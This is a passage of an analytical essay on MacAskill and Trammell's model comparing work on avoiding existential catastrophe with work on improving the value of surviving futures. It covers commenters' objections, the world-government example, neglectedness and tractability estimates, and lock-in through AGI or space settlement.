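MacAskill and Trammell give one counterargument. Nobody knows how much capability the best possible algorithms could get out of a given amount of computation. If they could get a lot, AI will become dangerous sooner, which makes a takeover more likely, but each unit of computation could also eventually produce more value. Preventing a takeover would then tend to save worlds with more potential value. Suppose that the risk is 30% and F is 15% if algorithms can be very efficient, and that the figures are 10% and 5% if they can't. With equal odds, the expected F of a saved world is 12.5%, compared with an average of 10% across all worlds. MacAskill and Trammell think their original argument is stronger, because it is unclear how closely efficiency is tied to either risk or value, but they call this debatable.

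A commenter called Larks thought competition was a much bigger problem for the argument. Rivalry between scientists, companies and countries has driven much of human progress, and it also drives the risk from AI. A world under a single all-powerful government might be more likely to survive but flourish less. If so, the worlds at greatest risk may be ones that would go unusually well if they survived.

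MacAskill agreed that competition had often worked well in the past, but added that today's decentralised world may not be so good once we count its treatment of animals and handling of existential risk. He doubted that we can learn much about the far future from this record. Liberal societies have done well partly because they are good at producing scientific and economic growth, but growth will no longer set the best societies apart once all of them have reached the limits of technology. Dividing resources widely has also made sense because the more a person has, the less they gain from having more, but this may not be true of cosmic resources.

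MacAskill also suggested that centralisation might have advantages. If value is linear in resources, a real chance of a near-best future can be better than a guarantee of an acceptable one, so the danger of a bad autocrat is a weaker objection than it seems. And if the value of the future is the product of several factors, it is better for them to succeed or fail together. Two factors that each have an even chance of success will both succeed a quarter of the time if they are independent, but half the time if one decision-maker gets both right or both wrong. He said he was "really torn" about centralisation and still leaned towards liberalism by default. His reply weakens the evidence that competition makes for a better future, but it doesn't show that competitive worlds are worse, which would have to be true to justify the discount.

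Ben West, another commenter, said that much of his estimate of the risk came from technical questions, such as how hard it is to align AI and how likely AI is to improve its own software explosively. These questions seem to have little to do with how well society is run. If they alone determined the risk, a saved world would be no worse than any other.

MacAskill answered that the relevant worlds are those where one's action made the difference. Alignment can't be impossibly hard in such a world, because someone managed to help. But nobody else had done what was needed, and he thought a world that left such a gap was likely to be "pretty messed up". This restores the link with bad government, but only to the extent that neglect is a sign of wider failure, since a small field can also miss a useful idea in a fairly well-run world.

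These objections leave even the direction of the effect uncertain for AI, and the fivefold discount is only an illustration. Lukas Gloor wrote in a 2022 comment on Trammell's post that he had used this kind of reasoning in many decisions about priorities but wasn't sure it had ever led to a useful conclusion.

### Actions that change both factors

An action can also make surviving worlds better or worse directly. As before, P is the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe and K is the expected value of the future if we avoid it, with the subscript *x* for the action and *b* for the baseline. *Beyond Existential Risk* splits the change in expected value, P<sub>x</sub>K<sub>x</sub> − P<sub>b</sub>K<sub>b</sub>, into the existential impact, (P<sub>x</sub> − P<sub>b</sub>) × K<sub>b</sub>, and the trajectory impact, P<sub>x</sub> × (K<sub>x</sub> − K<sub>b</sub>).

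MacAskill and Assadi apply this reasoning to a hypothetical choice about world government. In their example, small terrorist groups have gained access to bioweapons that could kill everyone on Earth. A strong world government would cut the risk of extinction from bioterrorism this century from 1% to zero. It would also reduce cultural and moral diversity and lock in more authoritarian control, making future civilisation 5% less valuable for as long as it lasts.

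Let K<sub>b</sub> be 1, so we measure everything against the future without a world government. P<sub>b</sub> is 0.99, P<sub>x</sub> is 1 and K<sub>x</sub> is 0.95. The existential impact is 0.01 × 1 = 0.01, and the trajectory impact is 1 × (−0.05) = −0.05. The net effect is −0.04, a loss of about 4%. Anyone who follows Maxipok, the rule of maximising the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe, would still have to choose the world government.

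The result depends on the risk being small. In this set-up, the government leaves expected value unchanged when the percentage of value lost equals the percentage points of risk removed, so it would be worth having if the risk of extinction were above 5%. If the risk were 20%, the government would raise expected value from 0.8 to 0.95.

Trajectory impact includes the effect of saving worse worlds, so it can be negative even when no world has become worse. In the two-state example, eliminating all risk raises P from 0.8 to 1 but lowers K from 12.0% to 10%, because a larger share of the surviving worlds are badly run. The existential impact is about 0.024 and the trajectory impact is about −0.020, which together give the gain of 0.0038.

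### Whether the future is all or nothing

If trajectory impacts were always tiny, we could safely look only at survival. MacAskill and Assadi think the main reason to believe they are tiny is a view they call Dichotomy. On this view, futures fall into two clusters, one near-worthless and one very good, with little probability in between, and nothing we do can move the future outside them. Dichotomy supports Maxipok if we can also shift probability from the bad cluster to the good one, and if differences within each cluster are very small. For example, if every surviving future were worth between 99% and 100% of the best, improving one could add at most one percentage point, while preventing an otherwise certain catastrophe would add about 99.

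Dichotomy is incompatible with an F of 10%. If nearly every future that isn't near-worthless is near-best, F must be close to 100%.

*Beyond Existential Risk* considers three ways to defend the view. One is that any civilisation good enough to achieve perhaps 1% of what is possible will keep improving until it achieves 90%. MacAskill and Assadi reply that an immortal dictator might learn what is good and not care, or might avoid moral arguments so as not to be persuaded.

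Wealth might lead even selfish people to do good. If more luxuries soon add little to someone's satisfaction but more spending on moral causes keeps adding to it, a very rich person with even a weak wish to do good will eventually spend nearly everything on it. MacAskill and Assadi reply that people may be wrong about what is good, and might fill galaxies with temples to their god. Some selfish desires are also hard to satisfy collectively. For example, only one person can be the richest, so if many people want to be, no amount of wealth will satisfy them all.

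Another defence is that value has an upper limit which most surviving civilisations would approach. This works only if the limit falls within a narrow range, low enough for most futures to get near it but well above what we have already achieved, since otherwise survival would add little. MacAskill and Assadi also find it implausible that badness has a limit, because a hellish civilisation ten times as large seems about ten times as bad. If badness has no limit, futures could vary enormously in value below zero, and making a terrible future less terrible could matter more than any gain above zero.

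The remaining defence is that the best use of resources is so much better than the others, perhaps a thousand times better, that any civilisation which doesn't pursue it achieves almost nothing. Some evidence for this is Bertrand Russell's remark that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of love's ecstasy. But perceived brightness, loudness and weight rise only with the logarithm of the physical stimulus, and pleasure may do the same, which would count against the defence. MacAskill and Assadi are agnostic about whether it holds.

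Their more general objection is that different groups may divide the universe between them. If those who pursue the best use of resources get 30% of the galaxies and everyone else produces almost nothing of value, the future is worth about 30%. That share could be any size, and a small change in it would change the future's value only slightly. The objection would be weaker if there were a vast number of independent groups, because the average value they produce might be much the same in every future and hard for anyone to influence.

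MacAskill and Assadi add that we should be uncertain about all these questions, and that a mixture of all-or-nothing and more gradual distributions is not all-or-nothing. They acknowledge an exception if the best futures would be far better if Dichotomy is true, because that case could then dominate the average even if it was unlikely. But the methods of comparing moral theories that give this result would give still more weight to ever more extreme theories, until the expected value had no finite limit.

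One critic of the paper thought this version of Dichotomy was too strong to be a fair target and proposed a weaker one. On this weaker version, most lock-ins that predictably move us away from the best outcomes would make the future less than a tenth as good as it would otherwise have been. A loss that large is an existential catastrophe in Bostrom's sense, so people who work on existential risk should already be trying to prevent it. The critic allowed for exceptions, such as an even split of the universe between a civilisation that uses it well and one that doesn't.

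Part of this dispute is about the definition of "existential catastrophe". Forethought's *Against Maxipok*, a short summary of the paper, describes it as a catastrophe that makes the future roughly as bad as extinction. Many of the critic's lock-ins would not count as existential catastrophes under that definition or under the SF model's near-zero cut-off.

The critic's view also implies that the size of a loss matters, however the terms are defined. A lock-in that removes 90% of the future's value does 18 times as much damage as one that removes 5%, as the world government does. Mild lock-ins would have to be 18 times as likely, or that much easier to prevent, to deserve the same attention. MacAskill and Assadi show that mild lock-ins are possible and that Maxipok gives the wrong answer about some of them, but they don't show that mild lock-ins make up much of what is at stake.

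The critic also objected to calling Maxipok false, since Bostrom offered it as a rule of thumb, which can fail in some cases and still produce better decisions than the alternatives. The world government is easy to recognize as a mistake when the 5% loss is given, but people facing the real choice would have to estimate that loss and might not agree on whether it was a loss. Another critic pointed out that rival powers such as the United States and China could agree not to end the world far more easily than they could agree on which values or institutions to make permanent.

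## From stakes to priorities: neglectedness and tractability

A problem can have enormous stakes and still be a poor use of an extra million dollars, either because plenty of people already work on it or because nobody knows how to make progress. MacAskill and Trammell therefore add estimates of neglectedness and tractability to their estimate of scale. They use a framework that Cotton-Barratt (2016) explained in the talk *Prospecting for Gold*, which splits the good done by an extra unit of resources into three factors:

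good done / extra unit = (good done / % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved / % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources / extra unit)

The three factors are scale, tractability and neglectedness, in that order. The equation is true by definition because the intermediate terms cancel. It helps only if the factors are easier to estimate than the total. Scale means the value of solving one more per cent of the problem, which is why MacAskill and Trammell prefer to compare equal fractions of each shortfall. Neglectedness is one divided by the resources the problem already gets. An extra $1 million is a 10% increase for a field with $10 million and a 0.1% increase for a field with $1 billion. Cotton-Barratt prefers the word "uncrowdedness" because people sometimes call a problem neglected when they mean that it deserves more money.

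### Latent demand for survival

MacAskill and Trammell guess that work on F is 10 to 100 times as neglected as work on S, counting money and labour and adjusting for quality. They agree that existential risk gets far too little attention, but expect it to get more as the dangers become obvious, because most people don't want to die.

MacAskill and Trammell use the value of a statistical life to show how much people might eventually pay to reduce their risk of death. The US government puts this value at about $10 million, so removing a 0.1-percentage-point risk of death is worth $10,000 to each person. For about 340 million Americans, this comes to $3.4 trillion, in line with the paper's "over $1 trillion". MacAskill and Trammell don't expect anyone to spend that much, but they think warning signs will turn part of this latent desire into money and political attention. They see almost no such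 desire to put distant galaxies to their best use, or to make the future under a misaligned AI somewhat better if it kills us all.

They take the calculation from Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, which argues that ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies preventing catastrophes without appealing to longtermism. Christopher Clay objected to MacAskill's use of the figure in the debate Tremlett hosted, and again in *The Value of a Statistical Life is not a good metric* (2025). He argued that governments apply it inconsistently, spending much more per life on air transport than on preventing disease, and that it mainly protects organisations from blame. Tremlett added that the US government would pay far more than $10 million per person to free a few hostages. He thought the figure was suited to much smaller trade-offs and could not measure the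 value of avoiding extinction.

Economists have extended it to catastrophes, though. Martin and Pindyck (2019), in *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes*, estimated that people would give up 10% or more of annual consumption to avoid major pandemics. But that is an estimate of willingness to pay, and the latent-demand argument depends on a prediction of what governments and donors will do. Clay and Tremlett's examples are better evidence about that. Even if the trillion-dollar figure were a hundred times too high, the demand for survival would still far exceed the demand for well-used galaxies. MacAskill and Trammell don't derive their estimate of 10 to 100 from that figure.

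The contrast is much weaker for some other parts of F. In a footnote to the forum copy, MacAskill and Trammell admit that people badly want to avoid authoritarian lock-in. They reply that we should compare the best opportunities within each area, and that very few people work on preventing military coups carried out with AI, though many oppose autocracy. In a May 2026 comment on Hutchinson (2026), *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*, MacAskill estimated that effective altruists and the AI safety community still put 10 to 100 times as much into AI safety as into preventing extreme concentrations of human power. His estimate leaves out the judges, journalists and politicians who resist such concentrations for other reasons.

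Neglectedness also matters only to the extent that returns diminish. *Against neglectedness* argues that effective altruists give it too much weight, and that criticism applies to some survival work. If a government is stockpiling protective masks, the millionth mask may protect about as many people as the first, so the size of the existing stockpile has little effect on the value of adding to it.

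### Can extra work improve the future?

MacAskill and Trammell write of tractability, "If the case for work on Flourishing fails, it probably fails here." One problem is that the lack of demand for such work also makes it harder to do. Someone who wants to reduce existential risk may only have to inform people of a danger they already care about, but someone who wants legal rights for AIs must persuade people to care, and may face opposition from those who profit from AIs without rights.

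Work on the quality of the future also offers fewer technical fixes that one actor can carry out alone. A foundation can pay for bunkers, germ-killing ultraviolet lights or alignment research, whereas AI rights and space governance need regulation, often at the international level. Some of these issues will arise only once AI is rapidly improving itself. By then there will be far more AI labour available to work on them, and work done today may be irrelevant or have unforeseen effects. MacAskill and Trammell accept that this often greatly reduces the value of early work, but say that even a 90% reduction can leave a lot of value.

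The work may also come too late, since AI safety took many years to become a field. They think the most neglected areas look better if artificial general intelligence (AGI) is at least three years away. In the debate Tremlett hosted, Colbourn, who campaigns for a moratorium, thought misaligned superintelligence was so near that such work was unlikely to produce results in time. Jordan Arel, commenting on Hutchinson's post in May 2026, also thought AGI might come soon, but saw this as a reason to work on the long-term future now, because most people may lose their influence over it once AGI arrives.

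MacAskill and Trammell find the history of AI safety most encouraging. A decade earlier, they had doubted that anyone could make progress on it, and there was almost nowhere to work or donate outside two small institutes. Research then clarified which approaches were promising, machine learning advanced, and founders built organisations that could use money and talent. Much of the early work was useful because it built a field that was ready when better opportunities appeared.

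A reader of Forethought's newsletter asked whether AI safety had really become tractable, and whether we are any safer now. This is a fair challenge, because the history of AI safety shows that a field can grow to use more money and people, which is easier to show than a reduction in risk. That history is better evidence that work on F can grow than that the work will succeed.

MacAskill and Trammell also propose working on what they call "baby" versions of later problems, as alignment researchers do when they study today's models. Choosing the values of current AI systems is practice for choosing those of a superintelligence, and rules about asteroid mining might set precedents for allocating resources outside the solar system. Hardly anyone is fighting over those resources yet, so sensible proposals might meet little resistance. F also covers many separate areas, so it would be surprising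 if all of them proved hopeless.

### Why tractability might vary little

A more general argument for optimism assumes logarithmic returns, meaning each doubling of resources solves about the same share of a problem. Suppose that share is normally 10%. If a problem is ten times less tractable, a doubling solves only 1%, so solving 10% takes ten doublings, or about 1,000 times the resources. If a problem is ten times more tractable, a single doubling solves nearly all of it, and large, neglected problems that easy must be rare. Most problems that look at all tractable should therefore fall within a hundredfold range of tractability.

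*Part 4: The law of logarithmic returns* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) predicts this pattern for fields with many dissimilar problems, such as research and lobbying, and supports the prediction with evidence that includes data on drug approvals.

MacAskill and Trammell nevertheless estimate that F is 10 to 100 times less tractable than S, and the upper figure fits badly with their own argument. If doubling the resources for survival removed 10% of the risk, doubling the resources for a problem 100 times less tractable would solve only 0.1% of it. Solving a tenth of it would then take 100 doublings, far more than the world could ever supply. A hundredfold gap stays within the normal range of tractability only if one more doubling of survival work would remove almost all existential risk, which nobody in this debate believes.

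So either 100 is too pessimistic, or F is one of the exceptions. MacAskill and Trammell allow for exceptions when a problem has no solution even in theory or when nobody has a plan for working on it, but they don't think either applies to the areas they recommend.

### Unpredictable effects

David Manheim's *...but is increasing the value of futures tractable?*, posted during the EA Forum's Existential Choices Debate Week in March 2025, argues that improving the future may be less tractable than reducing existential risk. We know the most plausible sources of existential risk, he argues, and have some ways of reducing them, if only by not building the dangerous thing. The futures in which we survive are far more varied, with no single "control knob" for their value, and nobody has much experience of steering a complex civilisation over thousands of years. He suspects that most attempts would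 help in some plausible futures and do harm in others, and that we couldn't tell which was more likely.

Suppose a project raises F by a fixed amount with probability *p* and otherwise lowers it by the same amount. Its expected effect is 2*p* − 1 times that amount, which is 10% of it if *p* is 55% and 1% if *p* is 50.5%. A tractability penalty of a factor of 10 to 100 is therefore about right if people can predict the direction of their effect only slightly better than chance. If they can do no better than chance, the expected effect is zero, however large or neglected the problem is.

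A commenter, Nick Laing, pointed to campaigns that improved the future, including those against slavery and poison gas. Most worked by winning concrete changes in the law and customs of their time, and he thought effective altruists should keep pursuing such changes. These examples are evidence against complete ignorance of how to improve the future, but they cover a few generations, while the SF model concerns perhaps a billion years.

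Tyler John, an AI researcher and adviser to philanthropists, replied that AI could remove the difficulty. He argued that if we can build AI agents with stable goals that we understand, and they become the most powerful things in the reachable universe, we can predictably choose the future by choosing their goals. Derek Shiller argued more generally that past attempts to shape the far future failed partly because people's goals drifted and outside events intervened, and that technology may help us build institutions that resist both.

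Manheim answered that AI alignment already tries to give powerful agents well-understood goals, and that most people would count this as preventing existential risk. He has a point about how people classify alignment, but choosing the goals is a separate task from making an AI follow them. If successful alignment could lead to either an ideal society or a mediocre one, choosing between them is work on F. However, John's argument shows that in this scenario work on F has little value unless alignment also succeeds.

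### Will the effects last?

Mogensen raised a related worry in the debate that Tremlett hosted. Extinction is permanent, but changes to values and institutions may fade unless some event locks them in. He asked MacAskill whether the case for work on F therefore depends on lock-in happening soon. MacAskill largely agreed, and relied on his view that lock-in this century is quite a bit more likely than extinction. Ten months later, in *Beyond Existential Risk*, he and Assadi made the weaker claim that lock-in is at least as likely.

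They describe two ways it could happen. The first is through AGI, which could enforce a constitution indefinitely because a digital agent can copy itself exactly, keep backups in many places and check its current goals against the original version. If AI helped a ruler become immortal, that would also remove one of the usual ways dictatorships end. The second is through space settlement. Star systems may be much easier to defend than to attack, because they are so far apart and defenders could surround themselves with dust or threaten to destroy what the attacker wants. If so, whoever settled a system first could keep it forever.

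Earlier events could matter by influencing these later ones. For example, a dictator who is secure for only ten years could use that time to gain another twenty, and develop AGI before those run out. Laws on digital rights might also affect who has power when the stars are divided up.

MacAskill and Assadi also point out that the wash-out objection has implications that some of its supporters don't want. If only the end of civilisation has permanent effects, we should work only on preventing it. AI alignment would then lose most of its importance too, because an AI that killed everyone would probably carry on a civilisation of its own.

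In May 2026, Michelle Hutchinson asked whether longtermists had good reasons for paying less attention to human extinction and more to risks such as extreme concentration of power. She found several. Alignment looks more promising than it did ten years ago, partly because language models have turned out to understand what people want. AI is advancing slowly enough for ambitious people to plan how to control it, but perhaps too fast for governments to adapt. American institutions also seem less able to restrain such people than she would have expected.

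But she also saw reasons unrelated to the evidence. Concentration of power is an issue longtermists can work on with a much wider public, and events such as the turnover on OpenAI's board have made it vivid. Hutchinson still felt strongly that the effects of our actions tend to fade over time, and noted that new technology has often overturned the balance of power. She decided to give risks other than extinction somewhat more priority than before, but worried that she was partly following the crowd.

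In his reply, MacAskill put the chance that an event by 2100 stops Earth-originating life from ever spreading to the stars below 1%. He put the chance of an event that meaningfully affects the long-term value of our civilisation above 50%, though somewhat lower if the effect must be predictable. The 1% excludes a valueless AI that spreads through space, which the SF model counts as a failure of S, so the comparison is less decisive for that model than it appears. Lock-in may also be likely without anyone being able to improve it. If lock-in has a 50% chance and our best efforts would improve its expected result by a hundredth of a point, those efforts add only half of that to F.

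Another commenter, Ben Millwood, noted that the effects of survival work also need to last, because it relies on later risk becoming very low. If space settlement lowers that risk, the distances that protect settlers from a shared disaster might also preserve their ideas and institutions. The view that only survival lasts needs a further argument.

### Multiplying the estimates

MacAskill and Trammell say that neglectedness and tractability approximately cancel out, and conclude that F is "at least in the same ballpark of priority" as S. They never multiply all three factors together. With their preferred scale ratio of 100, and then with the ends of their full range for scale, the results are:

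| Case | Scale | Neglectedness | Tractability | Advantage of F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scale of 100, least favourable | 100 | 10 | 1/100 | 10 |
| Scale of 100, most favourable | 100 | 100 | 1/10 | 1,000 |
| Full range, least favourable | 1.9 | 10 | 1/100 | 0.19 |
| Full range, most favourable | 9,801 | 100 | 1/10 | about 98,000 |

If neglectedness and tractability cancel, the advantage is about 100. An extra dollar would then do about a hundred times as much good spent on F as on S, which is a much stronger conclusion than "same ballpark". Perhaps MacAskill and Trammell trust their conclusion less than their numbers, with good reason. As an earlier example showed, counting pleasant but nearly worthless lock-ins consistently can cut the scale ratio from 36 to 2.7. A ratio of 2.7 gives an advantage between 0.27 and 27, which does fit "same ballpark".

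The extremes are also less likely than the table suggests, because more neglected problems are probably less tractable. People often neglect a problem because they can't see how to solve it, so areas that are 100 times as neglected may well be 100 times less tractable.

In the debate that Tremlett hosted, Tyler John offered a simpler test, asking how much more tractable survival work must be to deserve priority. He supposed that extinction is 90% likely and that the best futures are 1,000 times better than the default one. He calculated that survival work would have to be ten times as tractable, but his assumptions imply 111 times. If the default future is worth 1, its expected value is now 0.1. Preventing extinction raises this to 1, a gain of 0.9. Guaranteeing the best future for any survivors raises it to 100, a gain of 99.9, which is 111 times as large. Even someone very pessimistic about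 survival can therefore favour F if she thinks the default future is bad enough compared with the best.

### One priority or a mixture

MacAskill and Trammell also say that the SF model supports a diversified portfolio. They are right that the action with the best effect on S is unlikely to be the one with the best effect on S × F, but this doesn't mean that anyone should divide their efforts.

Suppose a donor could raise either S by 0.01 percentage points or F by 0.002 percentage points, when S is 80% and F is 10%. Giving everything to S adds 0.00001 to S × F, while giving everything to F adds 0.000016. Splitting the money equally adds 0.000013, the average of the two, plus an amount too small to matter. Under the model, a small actor therefore does best by putting everything into whichever option has the larger marginal gain.

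Because the model multiplies S and F, an actor large enough to change both noticeably can do better by splitting its spending between them, but the benefit is modest. Suppose the world could spend a fixed budget either on raising S from 80% to 100% or on raising F from 10% to 12.5%. Both would bring the total from 0.08 to 0.1. If progress is proportional to spending, splitting the budget equally gives 0.9 × 0.1125 = 0.10125, a gain only about 6% larger than from spending it all on one factor.

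The main case for a mixture is therefore diminishing returns. If returns are logarithmic, a community should divide its resources in proportion to scale multiplied by tractability. Neglectedness is left out because it depends on how the community has divided its resources so far. If F has 100 times the scale of S and between 1/100 and 1/10 of its tractability, F should get one to ten times as much as S, or 50 to 91% of the total. On MacAskill and Trammell's estimate of neglectedness, F now gets only about 1 to 9%. Cotton-Barratt distinguishes between how much the world should spend on a problem in total and how valuable additional spending would be. The ideal portfolio can include plenty of survival work even if every additional dollar should go to F for a long time.

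Uncertainty is a weaker reason to spread resources. Someone who maximises expected value doesn't need to hedge, but she should fund research that might change her mind. MacAskill and Trammell think so little is known about the tractability of F that it is worth investing something to find out. One reader of Forethought's newsletter suggested dealing with existential risk first if it is especially high in the coming years. MacAskill agreed in principle, but only if other people will do the postponed work later, and said that people overstate the case for waiting.

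MacAskill and Trammell expect that personal fit will often decide which priority an individual should work on. Suppose the typical person would do ten times as much good by working on F. A biosecurity expert who is 20 times as effective in her own field as she would be in space governance should still stay in biosecurity. If the typical advantage were 1,000 times, very few people would be specialised enough to outweigh it, so this advice also assumes that the two priorities are fairly close.

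They think the work suits generalist researchers who are comfortable in a field without settled methods, take unusual ethical ideas seriously and understand how AI might accelerate its own progress. The most useful work at present is basic research on strategy and founding organisations. They recommend that many others build up skills or savings until there are more opportunities. Money may be especially valuable because Open Philanthropy, a large foundation that funds work on AI takeover and pandemics, would not want to fund many of these areas. They advise many people to stay in existential-risk work because they would lose too much by switching. Skills and savings help only if there is time to use them, so the advice to build them up is hard to follow for anyone who expects AGI within a year or two.

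John said in the debate Tremlett hosted that the expected value of better futures seemed far higher to him, but that he spent more of his resources on extinction risk. He said this was partly because "I'd really prefer not to die in my 30s".
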